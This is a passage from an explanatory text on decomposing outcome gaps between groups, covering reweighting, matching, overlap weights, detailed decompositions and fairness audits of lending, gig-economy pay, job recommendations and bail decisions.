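Some economists correct the shrinkage by adding the group indicator back into the pooled regression, which restores the 8.2 points in the loan example. Flachaire and Picard advise against this when the gap varies between cells. In one of their artificial examples, the corrected figure is 0.81, while averaging the gap over each group's own mix gives 0.21 and 0.13. An overlap mix may not resemble either group, because it gives the most weight to evenly mixed cells even if they contain few people.

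### When some people have no counterpart

The reference mix also determines which applicants need counterparts in the other group. Suppose B has another 250 applicants with very high debt, of whom the lender approves 20%, and A has none. B's overall approval rate falls to 51.2% and the crude gap grows to 30.8 points. The unexplained part is still 9 points over A's mix, because everyone in A has a counterpart in B. Averaging over B's mix requires A's approval rate for very high debt, but A has no such applicants. Averaging over the pooled population requires everyone in each group to have a counterpart in the other.

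A regression produces a figure anyway. If h is 0, 1 or 2 for low, high or very high debt, A's regression is 0.90 − 0.40h, which predicts an approval rate of 10% at h = 2. This is 10 points below B's actual rate. Including this prediction reduces the unexplained part over B's mix from 7 points to 3.6, but the prediction can't be checked against the data. Software often gives no warning that the regression has extrapolated.

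The economist Hugo Ñopo proposed a method in 2008 that keeps such people separate. It matches members of the two groups who have exactly the same covariate values, and splits the crude gap into four parts. For the loans, these are:

- the unexplained part among matched people, averaged over B's mix: 7 points
- the explained part among matched people: 16 points
- the effect of B's unmatched members, which is their share of B times the difference between the matched and unmatched approval rates: 0.2 × (59 − 20) = 7.8 points
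- the effect of A's unmatched members, which is zero here.

The four parts add up to 30.8 points, and none of them relies on a prediction for people who don't exist. But exact matches become rare as the number of covariates grows. Flachaire and Picard cite a study by Strittmatter and Wunsch of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. When it compared people on the ten variables that best explained men's wages, 55% of the women in the private sector had no comparable man. The unexplained part among matched people would then describe fewer than half of the women in that sector.

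### Extreme weights and effective sample size

If only a few people in one group resemble those in the other, weighting can still match the groups, but those few people may dominate the result. Li and colleagues compared medical spending by 10,130 white, 1,522 Asian and 5,558 Hispanic adults in an American survey from 2009, using 29 covariates on health and background. When they weighted the white and Asian adults to match the two groups combined, one Asian woman received 32% of the total weight assigned to the Asian adults. Her body mass index of 55.4, the highest in her group, made her covariates far more typical of the white adults.

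The *effective sample size* measures how much precision such weights cost. For weights w, it is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

a formula based on work by the statistician Leslie Kish. In the original loan example, weighting B to A's mix gives 400 people a weight of 2 and 600 people a weight of 1/3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,667, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,667 = 600. The weighted approval rate is about as precise as an unweighted rate from 600 people would be, if outcomes vary equally at each level of debt.

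| Reference mix | Effective size of A | Effective size of B |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 1,000 | 600 |
| B's | 500 | 1,000 |
| Both groups pooled | 800 | 857 |
| Overlap | 862 | 806 |

One person carries 32% of the weight, so the effective sample size of the 1,522 Asian adults is at most 10. An analyst can calculate the effective sample size before looking at any outcomes, and one this low is a reason to choose a different mix. It does not measure bias, however, so a poor propensity model can still produce a large one.

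A common response to extreme weights is *trimming*, which means removing people whose propensity scores are close to 0 or 1. The choice of cutoffs can change the estimate substantially. Li and colleagues estimated the gap in spending between white and Hispanic adults over the two groups combined. It was $512 with everyone included, $446 after they removed people with scores below 0.01 or above 0.99, and $1,247 with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95. There is no rule for choosing the right cutoffs, and each choice produces a different population that is hard to describe. Flachaire and Picard point out that trimming can also be read as assuming that the people removed face no unexplained gap.

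Neumark's pooled coefficients avoid both extrapolation and extreme weights. Where one group is nearly absent, the pooled average is close to the other group's own average, so the method compares those people mostly with themselves. In the loan example, B's 250 applicants with very high debt would add nothing to the unexplained part. This keeps the estimate stable, but an auditor might well want to know whether the lender treats those applicants worst.

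### Overlap weights

Overlap weights reduce each person's influence gradually instead of using a cutoff. They weight each person by the probability of belonging to the other group. If e(x) is the probability of belonging to A, members of A get the weight 1 − e(x) and members of B get e(x). For low debt, e is 2/3, so A's 800 applicants get a weight of 1/3 each and B's 400 get 2/3, which gives each group a total weight of about 267. For high debt, each group's total is 150. The single regression implied the same mix of low and high debt, but here the analyst chooses it explicitly.

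No overlap weight can exceed 1, so no single person can dominate the weighted averages. Li and colleagues also prove that if the propensity scores come from an ordinary logistic regression, the weighted averages of all its covariates are exactly equal in the two groups. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, overlap weights have the smallest large-sample variance of any weights that balance the groups.

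| Population for the comparison | White minus Asian spending (standard error) | White minus Hispanic spending (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2,772 (225) | $2,563 (177) |
| Overlap | $1,302 (220) | $1,292 (161) |
| Both groups combined | $2,458 (576) | $512 (359) |
| White adults | $2,624 (634) | $51 (508) |

With the overlap mix, the gaps for Asian and Hispanic adults are almost equal, but with the white adults' mix, one is fifty times the other. This change may partly reflect real differences between the populations. But for the white and Asian adults, the weights meant to match the combined population or the white adults failed to do so, and left the covariates less balanced than no weighting. Those two estimates therefore do not reliably describe their intended populations.

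Li and Li's *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis* (2022) discusses the same three kinds of weights for studies of health care. They explain that describing differences between racial groups requires weaker assumptions than estimating a causal effect. The comparison still requires overlap, because otherwise some people in one group have no similar people in the other to be compared with.

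Overlap weights work best when the people who could plausibly belong to either group are of interest in themselves. In medicine they often are, since doctors most need evidence about patients who might reasonably receive either of two treatments. Overlap weights suit a lender less well, because they give little weight to applicants from B with debts that are rare in A, and none to the 250 with very high debt, however the lender treats them. The weighted mix of applicants also changes with the sizes of the groups, so the result is unsuitable for comparing lenders or years.

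In *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) regard estimates for the overlap population and the combined population as complementary. The two differ only if overlap is incomplete and the gap varies with the covariates, so a large difference is a reason to examine both conditions. An auditor could report the overlap estimate beside the average gaps over A's and B's own covariate mixes, along with the effective sample sizes and the number of people in each group who have no counterpart in the other.

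## Dividing the explained part among several covariates

Suppose a lender's records include debt, income and postcode, and together these explain most of the gap between A and B. A court might accept debt but not postcode as a reason for refusing a loan. The lender could also change the weight it gives one factor but not the others. An auditor therefore often wants to know how many points of the gap each covariate contributes. Economists call this breakdown a *detailed decomposition*.

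### Contributions in a linear model

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition gives these contributions directly. With B as the reference group,

explained part = Σ (x̄<sub>Aj</sub> − x̄<sub>Bj</sub>) · b<sub>Bj</sub>, summed over the covariates j.

Each term, a difference in averages times a coefficient, is one covariate's contribution. Measuring debt in euros instead of dollars doesn't change it.

The contributions can have opposite signs, which the total alone does not show. Giesecke and Jann compare the wages of German men and women aged 25 to 55. Men's log wages were 0.205 higher on average, and with men as the reference group the explained part is 0.090. Experience contributes 0.110. Education contributes −0.019, narrowing the gap, because the women had slightly more education than the men.

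### Why the order of adding covariates matters

Many analysts start with the crude gap, add covariates one at a time to a single regression with a group indicator, and attribute to each covariate the resulting change in the indicator's coefficient. The amount attributed to each covariate then depends on the order in which they add the covariates.

Suppose the lender in the original loan example also recorded income:

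| | Low debt, high income | Low debt, low income | High debt, high income | High debt, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 70% | 10% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of B | 30% | 10% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| A's approval rate | 95% | 55% | 75% | 35% |
| B's approval rate | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The approval rates at each level of debt are the same as before, and so is the crude gap of 23 points. But A's advantage is now 5 points in every column. In both groups, high debt lowers the approval rate by 20 points and low income lowers it by 40. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the credits are:

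| Method | Debt | Income | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add debt, then income | 14.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Add income, then debt | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5 |
| Use the full regression for both | 8 | 10 | 5 |

Applicants with high debt tend to have low incomes, so the share assigned to whichever covariate comes first includes part of the other's effect. When income comes second, its share reflects only the difference in income between A and B applicants with the same debt, which is much smaller than the overall difference. If debt and income were unrelated within each group, the order would not matter.

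The last row of the table uses the remedy that Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, derived from the formula for omitted-variable bias:

1. Fit one regression with the marker for group and all the covariates.
2. For each covariate, calculate the difference between the two groups' averages.
3. Multiply each difference by the covariate's coefficient in the full regression.

For the loans, 20% of A and 60% of B have high debt, so debt contributes (0.2 − 0.6) × (−20) = 8 points. Low incomes are also less common in A (22.5%) than in B (47.5%), so income contributes (0.225 − 0.475) × (−40) = 10 points. The contributions always add up to the crude gap minus the adjusted gap, here 23 − 5 = 18 points. Gelbach shows that the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a special case of the method.

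*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a worked example for the statistics package PyFixest, uses 4,165 American wage records from 1976 to 1982. Men's log wages were 0.474 higher than women's. Ethnicity accounts for 0.038 of this gap if the analyst adds it first and 0.022 if the analyst adds it last, after education, experience, occupation, industry and year. Gelbach's method attributes 0.023 to ethnicity.

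The men's and women's records were spread over the years in the same proportions, so the year of the record can't explain any of the gap, and Gelbach's method assigns it exactly zero. Yet adding the year to the regression widened the adjusted gap by 0.004 with one ordering of the covariates and 0.006 with another, because it changed the coefficients of the other covariates.

The contributions in Gelbach's decomposition still depend on which covariates the analyst includes. Without income in the records, debt's contribution would be 14.8 points instead of 8. The contributions also leave out any effect that one covariate has through another. If low incomes force people to borrow, part of debt's 8 points is due to income, and no regression of approvals on debt and income can show how much.

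### Dividing the unexplained part

It is tempting to divide the unexplained part in the same way, for example to find out how much of it comes from the lender weighing debt differently for A and B. In the original example with debt alone, A's regression was 0.90 − 0.40h and B's was 0.80 − 0.35h, where h is 1 for high debt. Over B's mix, the unexplained part is

(0.90 − 0.80) + 0.6 × (−0.40 + 0.35) = 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07.

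The constant contributes 10 points and debt −3. But the analyst could equally well have used a marker for low debt, which makes high debt the omitted category, also called the base. The regressions are then 0.50 + 0.40l for A and 0.45 + 0.35l for B, and the same calculation gives

(0.50 − 0.45) + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

The constant now contributes 5 points and debt 2. The different treatment of debt seems to favour B in the first version and A in the second, although both versions give the same predictions and the same total of 7 points. The constant is the gap among people in the base category, so changing the base changes what it measures.

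The explained part doesn't have this problem, because a covariate's total contribution to it doesn't depend on the base category. If the covariate has more than two categories, the contribution of each category still does.

In the German wage data, Giesecke and Jann recorded education in four categories. Education contributes 0.092 to the unexplained part if the lowest category is the base and 0.031 if medium vocational education is the base, but the unexplained part is 0.100 either way. Numerical covariates have the same problem if their zero point is arbitrary. Measuring years of education from the sample average instead of from zero reduced education's contribution from 0.052 to 0.0005 and moved the rest into the constant.

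In *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, Jann (2008) concludes that these contributions are meaningful only for covariates with a natural zero. For categories, a common fix is to measure each category against the average of them all. This gives the same result as repeating the decomposition with each category in turn as the base and averaging the results. For the loans, the constant then contributes 7.5 points and debt contributes −0.5. But Jann points out that the analyst could instead weight the categories by how common they are. With 60% of all applicants in the low-debt category, this gives 8 and −1. The fix makes results reproducible, but the choice of average is still arbitrary.

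An auditor who wants to know where the 7 points come from can split them by type of applicant instead of by coefficient. Low-debt applicants account for 0.4 × 10 = 4 points and high-debt applicants for 0.6 × 5 = 3. This split doesn't depend on the base, and it shows which applicants the lender treats differently.

### Shapley values for models that are not linear

If covariates interact, even a perfect model of the outcome doesn't give each covariate a single effect. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have both high debt and low income. In the table above, these applicants make up 12.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. The 25-point gap in refusal rates comes entirely from the covariates, but the effect of reducing an applicant's debt depends on their income.

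We can still divide the gap by reweighting B's applicants to match A one covariate at a time. If we match debt first, the share of B refused falls to 12.5%, which closes the whole gap, so we attribute all 25 points to debt. This happens because, in both groups, 62.5% of high-debt applicants have low incomes. If we match income first, the share refused falls to 17.8%, so we attribute 19.7 points to income and the remaining 5.3 to debt.

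Shapley values, which the previous section used to average over reference groups, can also average over these orders. Debt gets 15.1 points and income 9.9. With m covariates, covariate j gets

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other covariates, |S| is the number of covariates in the set, and v(S) is B's average outcome after matching the covariates in S to A. The contributions add up to the explained part, and the analyst doesn't have to choose an order. But 20 covariates have more than a million subsets, so in practice analysts often use a random sample of them.

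The average also gives every order the same weight, even when some make more sense than others. If income largely determines debt, matching income first is more reasonable, and averaging the result with that from the reverse order gives a figure with no clear meaning. For nonlinear models, Powers, Yoshioka and Yun wrote a Stata command that uses other published methods to address the results' dependence on the order and on the omitted category.

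### Functional decompositions and a counterexample

Machine learning researchers have other ways to take a complicated model apart. A *functional decomposition* writes a model's prediction as a sum of simpler functions:

f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = constant + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + f<sub>12</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>).

One way to divide the unexplained part is to fit a flexible model to each group, decompose both models, and compare them function by function. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, show that this can go wrong even in very simple cases.

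One popular method, *functional ANOVA*, chooses the functions so that each one except the constant averages zero over the population's covariate mix. Suppose the average outcome is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> in both populations, so the unexplained part is zero. The covariates are independent, x<sub>2</sub> averages zero in both populations, and x<sub>1</sub> averages zero in the first and μ in the second. The function for x<sub>1</sub> is then x<sub>1</sub> in the first population and x<sub>1</sub> − μ in the second, while the constants are 0 and μ. Subtracting the first population's functions from the second's therefore gives −μ for x<sub>1</sub> and μ for the constant, although both differences should be zero.

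The same error appears with a lender that approves 90% of low-debt applicants and 50% of high-debt applicants in both groups. With the usual debts, the constants are the overall approval rates, 82% for A and 66% for B. The method would give A a 16-point advantage in the constant and a 16-point disadvantage in the treatment of debt, although the lender treats both groups alike. The two errors cancel, so only the division of the total is wrong. This is worse than the problem with the omitted category, because Oaxaca-Blinder at least gives zero for every term when the two regressions are identical.

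*Accumulated local effects*, another common method, averages the model's slope along one covariate over the other covariates, then adds up these averages along that covariate. In Quintero and colleagues' example, the outcome is x<sub>1</sub> · x<sub>2</sub> in both populations. The slope along x<sub>1</sub> is x<sub>2</sub>, which averages 0 in one population and μ in the other, so the estimated effect of x<sub>1</sub> differs between them.

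These errors are hard to avoid with functional ANOVA. When the covariates are independent and their effects add up, the method divides the unexplained part correctly only if the average of every covariate, after any transformation in the model, is the same in both populations. An auditor would rarely need to adjust for covariates whose averages already match. More generally, if all of one population's covariate values occur in the other but in different proportions, the method fails for some outcome function.

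Quintero and colleagues rule out the error by requiring that the decomposition not depend on the population's covariate mix. They prove that this condition is sufficient for both categorical and continuous covariates. Their proof that it is also necessary covers only smooth decompositions with categorical covariates. An early version of functional ANOVA meets the condition by averaging over a uniform distribution, in which all covariate values are equally common. But this average relies on predictions for combinations that may hardly exist, such as a very high income with a very low credit score, and a flexible model can predict almost anything for them. Researchers adopted the real covariate mix to avoid this problem, but doing so violates the condition, and the paper does not resolve the conflict.

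A possible compromise is to decompose both groups' models over the same pooled mix. Identical models would then always have identical functions, and most of the averaging would use combinations that occur in at least one group. The choice of mix would still affect the division, just as changing the weights changed the loan result from 7.5 and −0.5 to 8 and −1.

### Dividing a gap in accuracy by variable

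The outcome in such an analysis can also be a model's error. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) study models that are less accurate in a new population, such as patients with a particular disease. They split the loss of accuracy into a part due to differences in the distribution of covariates and a part due to differences in the distribution of outcomes given the covariates. They then measure how much each variable contributes to each part.

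For the covariate part, they separate basic characteristics, such as age and sex, from the other variables, such as diagnoses, and divide only the contribution of these other variables. They choose some of them, give those their distribution in the new population, and let the rest depend on them as in the old population, just as incomes shifted with debts when we matched B's debts to A's. For the conditional outcomes, they adjust the old population's predicted risks using only the chosen variables and the basic characteristics.

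Each of these partial changes is a hypothesis about what differs between the populations, and the method scores how well it fits. Let Δ(x) be the actual change in the error rate among people of type x, and Δ<sub>S</sub>(x) the change that would occur if only the variables in S had shifted. The score is

v(S) = 1 − average of [Δ<sub>S</sub>(x) − Δ(x)]² / average of Δ(x)².

The score equals 1 if the partial change reproduces the real change for every type of person. Shapley values then divide the score among the variables, so each variable receives a share of the variation in accuracy changes, not points of the gap. A variable could score highly because it raises accuracy for some people and lowers it for others, even if it has no effect on the overall gap.

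The estimates combine predictions and weights, as described earlier. In simulations, their 90% confidence intervals approached 90% coverage as the samples grew, but intervals based on predictions alone did not.

Another simulation changed the distribution of one variable, Z<sub>1</sub>, which influenced a second, Z<sub>2</sub>. The new method ranked Z<sub>1</sub> as more important, while an Oaxaca-Blinder analysis and two other methods ranked Z<sub>2</sub> higher. The test favoured the new method, because the simulated change had exactly the form that the method assumes.

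A more practical test was whether the rankings help to repair a model. Feng and colleagues simulated a change in the conditional outcomes and updated the model using only the variables that each method ranked highest:

| Method for ranking variables | Accuracy with the top variable | With the top two | With the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Change in logistic coefficients | 78% | 80% | 81% |
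| Random forest predicting errors | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Oaxaca-Blinder | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Logistic regression predicting errors | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The new method did best with one variable, but simpler methods nearly caught up once the update used two or three.

The first real-data example is a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but only 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because their covariates differed. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two populations, so comparing averages gave little guidance. The new method identified two of the 16 diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past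 substance use. There was too little data to tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

In the second case, the accuracy of a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance fell from 84% to 66% in Louisiana. The main cause was a difference in conditional outcomes, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having public insurance in the two states. Annual income was by far the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may be the reason, but the method can't test this.

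### Attributing a gap in predictions to subgroups

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a difference in a model's average prediction among changes in specific subgroups, such as the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. This lets an auditor see which people's incomes differ, not just that income matters. The model is the same for both populations, so the difference comes entirely from their covariates.

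The subgroups come from a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each question, the method records what share of the people who reach it answer yes. It then switches these shares from one population's values to the other's in every possible combination, recalculates the average prediction each time, and assigns each share its Shapley value.

The shares have to be calculated only among applicants who reach the question. If the analyst instead switched the proportion of all applicants in one final category, the proportions would no longer add up to 100%, and the result would depend on how the analyst rescaled them. In one of Bewley and colleagues' examples, rescaling attributed part of the difference to a category that contained 25% of people in both populations.

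They applied the method to a tree that predicts house prices in California. The average prediction was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. Two differences accounted for more than half of this gap. In high-income areas, a larger share of houses had over six rooms, and a smaller share of those large houses had more than one bedroom. The second difference is odd as a description of houses, but it shows what the model had learned to associate with high prices.

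Forests of many trees and neural networks don't reduce to a single tree. For a forest, the method uses the tree that leaves the smallest residual, and for a neural network it grows a new tree. The residual is the part of the difference that the tree's questions don't capture. Bewley and colleagues call it "unexplained", but it has nothing to do with unequal treatment. Across 250 comparisons between American states and years, using census data, the residual averaged less than 6% of the difference for every type of model.

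A small residual doesn't mean that the explanation is the only possible one. The lender that refuses only applicants with both high debt and low income can be written as either of two trees:

| First question | Points from the first question | Points from the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Is debt high? | 25 | 0 |
| Is income low? | 16.8 | 8.2 |

In the first tree, the second question is about income among high-debt applicants, and the answers are the same in both groups. In the second tree, it is about debt among low-income applicants, and the answers differ between the groups. Both trees make the same decisions and leave no residual, but the first attributes the whole gap to debt and the second attributes two-thirds of it to income. An auditor can check for this by growing several trees with different first questions and seeing whether the same subgroups remain important.

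## Auditing decisions, prices and recommendations

An auditor usually knows what each person received from a lender, an employer or an online platform, but not everything the decision depended on. Much of the argument over a published audit is therefore about which covariates are missing and which ones the auditor should have left out.

### Drivers' pay at Uber

Uber paid its American drivers by a formula based on the time and distance of each trip, and neither the formula nor the algorithm that assigned trips used the driver's gender. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues analysed the records of more than a million drivers and found that women still earned about 7% less per hour than men. Some of the researchers were current or former Uber employees.

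They divided the gap with Gelbach's method, and three factors account for all of it:

- **Speed** accounts for about half. Men drove 2.2% faster, so they completed more trips.
- **Experience** accounts for about a third. Men drove more hours a week and were less likely to quit, so they had more trips behind them. Men and women improved at the same rate per trip.
- **Location** accounts for the rest. Men drove more often in places with short waits and high prices. Women were less likely to drive in unsafe areas, which paid better, mainly because they lived elsewhere.

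The unexplained part is therefore about zero, as expected from a formula that doesn't use gender. Riders, who could still have treated women differently, cancelled on men and women about equally often and gave them similar ratings. The division of the explained part is more informative.

Economists and computer scientists read that division differently. The economics blog post *The Uber Pay Gap* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) concludes that "It's not discrimination". *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning, accepts the calculations but argues that each of the three factors could reflect discrimination. Women might quit because riders harass them, and the study did not examine why they quit. The gender gap in participation, a factor of 2.7, was far larger than the gap in pay. Riders might also punish women, but not men, for driving fast.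 Or fast driving might be a worse service because it causes more accidents, and Uber's algorithm might fail to account for that.

The chapter has no data on harassment or on how riders react to speed, so these are hypotheses. To test them, an auditor would need more data, such as drivers' reasons for leaving. According to the chapter, Uber could act on the results without settling the argument, for instance by making harassment easier to report, warning drivers who speed, and teaching new drivers what experienced ones know.

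### Mortgages without credit scores

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most American lenders to report their mortgage applications to the government. Journalists had long used the public version of these data to show that lenders refused Black applicants more often than White ones. The industry replied that the data lacked three things lenders rely on: the applicant's debt payments relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and the credit score. In 2019 the government began to publish the first two.

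The news organisation The Markup then tested whether they explained the gap (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). From 17 million records for 2019, the journalists kept 2.4 million applications that lenders had granted or refused, all for loans without government insurance to buy a home to live in. They fitted one logistic regression with 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, both new ratios, the type of lender, and the share of White residents in the neighbourhood. They reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as similar White applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

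These figures are odds ratios, so "times as likely" is not quite right. If a lender refuses 8% of White applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means that it refuses 13.5% of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the White rate and a gap of 5.5 percentage points. The error is small here because refusals are rare, but it can be large when the odds ratio is larger. The Markup reported that applicants with the heaviest debts were "nearly 46 times as likely to be denied" as those with healthy ones. Lenders refused about 10% of White applicants with lighter debts, and 46 times that rate would be an impossible 460%. An odds ratio of 46 would raise a refusal rate of 10% to 84%.

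Trade associations and several lenders objected that the adjustment still left out credit scores, which the government withholds to protect applicants' privacy. The median score of Black applicants was 694, nearly 60 points below that of White applicants. Lenders also cited credit history in 33% of refusals of Black applicants and 21% of refusals of White applicants. Leaving out the scores therefore probably makes the adjusted gap too large. But adjusting for the share of White residents could make it too small if lenders disfavour certain neighbourhoods.

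The industry also complained that the analysis left out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which are meant for people with small deposits and lower credit scores. This matters less, because there was a gap for both kinds of loan. Black applicants obtained 61% of the conventional loans they applied for and almost 65% of the FHA loans, while White applicants obtained about 75% of both.

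The Markup's local results need more caution than its national ones. It ran the regression for 959 metropolitan and smaller areas, got usable results for 128, and reported disparities in the 89 where at least one group had a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.5 or more. Selecting areas for their high estimates favours those where chance pushed the estimate up. Chicago's ratio of 2.5 for Black applicants is based on 57,155 applications, so it is less likely to be inflated in this way than the figures for small cities.

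### Mortgages with credit scores

Economists in the Federal Reserve System could use the confidential version of the same data, which includes the scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for purchase and refinance loans, with and without government insurance.

Their data also include automated recommendations on whether to approve a loan. Lenders enter most applications into a system run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA, government-backed bodies that buy or insure mortgages. The system makes its recommendation without using race or neighbourhood. Lenders can overrule it, and many apply stricter rules of their own.

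| Adjustment | Extra refusals, Black applicants | Extra refusals, Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, both ratios, income, loan amount, county, month and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

All comparisons are with White applicants. The last row compares people who applied to the same lender, so it leaves out any disparity that arises because some groups apply to stricter lenders.

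At a White refusal rate of 8%, a gap of 2 percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, compared with The Markup's 1.8. The two studies cover different loans, but credit scores and the automated recommendations probably account for much of the difference. Bhutta and colleagues note that other recent studies without credit scores also find large gaps, of 7 to 10 points.

The gap has also shrunk over time. In the early 1990s, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found an adjusted gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, using similarly detailed records. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law. Automation may have helped too, but the adjusted gap was no smaller at lenders that had automated more of the process.

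The study used the automated systems' recommendations to test whether the last 2 points come from risks missing from the data. These systems can't use race, so if they recommend refusing Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the two groups must differ in something unrecorded, such as savings. The systems recommended refusing Black applicants 1.5 points more often. For Hispanic and Asian applicants the corresponding gap was close to zero, so their remaining gaps of 1 and 1.4 points are harder to attribute to the risks the systems consider.

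Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders, measuring each lender's strictness by how often it refused White applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger adjusted gaps (the correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants), and the least strict had gaps near zero. They conclude that strict rules about unrecorded risks produce at least part of the gap.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because discrimination could produce the same pattern. Suppose every lender refuses Black applicants 25% more often than White applicants with equal finances. A lender that refuses 4% of White applicants then has a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that refuses 12% has a gap of 3 points. The researchers also found that stricter lenders' borrowers fell behind on payments less often, even among borrowers with similar recorded risks. This suggests that strict rules screen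 out some risk that the records miss, but it doesn't show how much of the gap those rules cause.

In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version, Bhutta and colleagues keep the same conclusion, that unrecorded factors "at least partially explain" the remaining 1 to 2 points. They examine only whether lenders treat applicants with the same finances differently, not whether lenders should impose stricter rules than the automated systems when the government bears most of the risk. They also find that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications, but they may have given those applicants less help in completing them.

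### Job recommendations in France

A recommender system shows people a ranked list, so there is no single decision to audit. In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) instead used the characteristics of the top-ranked job as the outcomes. They audited a system that they had helped develop with the French public employment service, which was not using it at the time. The system learned from past hires which jobs suited which people. It received job seekers' work history, CVs and other details that can reveal gender, but not gender itself.

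The covariates were people's qualifications and what they said they were looking for, including wage, occupation, location and hours. A classifier using these covariates predicted gender correctly about 88% of the time, so the researchers kept only people whose estimated probability of being a woman was between 5% and 95%. This left about two-thirds of the 358,682 people registered in one week of 2022.

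| Top recommendation, women minus men | Everyone | People with counterparts | Also adjusted for search and qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| In a male-dominated occupation | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |
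| Match with the person's own criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

Bied and colleagues report that 17% of the wage gap is unexplained. They divide the 0.4% gap in the last column by the 2.3% gap in the first, but the two columns cover different populations. Among the people they could compare, the wage gap is 1.6%, so the unexplained share is 0.4/1.6, or 25%. The gaps were larger among the third of job seekers they couldn't compare, and the audit can't show whether the system treated those people fairly.

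The estimate also comes from a model that assumes the gap is the same at every combination of covariates. If the gap varies, the result is an overlap-weighted average, like the coefficient of a single regression, rather than the average over women's mix of covariates that the study's formula describes.

Women's recommended jobs were closer to home than men's on average, but after adjustment for search criteria and qualifications, they were 0.4 km further away. The last row is the most troubling, because more than half of the gap in how well the jobs matched people's criteria remains after adjustment. Differences in what men and women say they want can't easily explain this, since the measure compares each job with that person's own stated wishes.

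The researchers compared the recommendations with labour market outcomes to judge whether the system made inequality worse. Among people who found jobs, women's actual wages were 1.0% lower than those of men with the same criteria and qualifications, while the wages in their recommendations were 0.5% lower. The gap in male-dominated occupations was 14 points in hires and 6 points in recommendations. The gaps in people's own applications were similar to those in hires. The system therefore seems to reproduce existing gaps or narrow them. However, applications are an imperfect record of what people want, since women may not apply to employers they expect to reject them.

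The researchers then trained a version whose internal representation of each person carried little information about gender. Among people who found jobs, this cut the crude gap in recommended wages from 1.2% to 0.1%. It also made the recommendations slightly worse. The share of people whose top 20 recommendations included the job they took fell from 36.6% to 34.8% for women, a larger drop than the fall from 33.3% to 32.0% for men.

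Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, had used the same technique on 900,000 CVs and 12 million vacancies. It removed the gap in recommended salaries, and they concluded that it reduced wage discrimination. That conclusion needs further support, because the French results show that most of a crude gap can come from what job seekers ask for. In that case, closing the whole gap means showing some women jobs with hours or locations they did not want.

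### Standardising over the true outcome

Credit scores and search criteria are covariates that someone chose to record. An alternative is to compare people who would have behaved the same way. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this for New York City judges, who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. They treated the purpose of detention as preventing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Their adjusted gap compares White and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, that is, whether they would commit misconduct if released:

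adjusted gap = (1 − μ) · gap among those who would not + μ · gap among those who would,

where μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. This is ordinary standardisation with one yes-or-no covariate, and everyone's mix is the reference mix. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the covariate for people the judge detained.

The solution uses the fact that the adjusted gap depends on the detained defendants only through one number for each race, the share μ<sub>r</sub> who would commit misconduct if all were released. Given that number, each released defendant gets the weight

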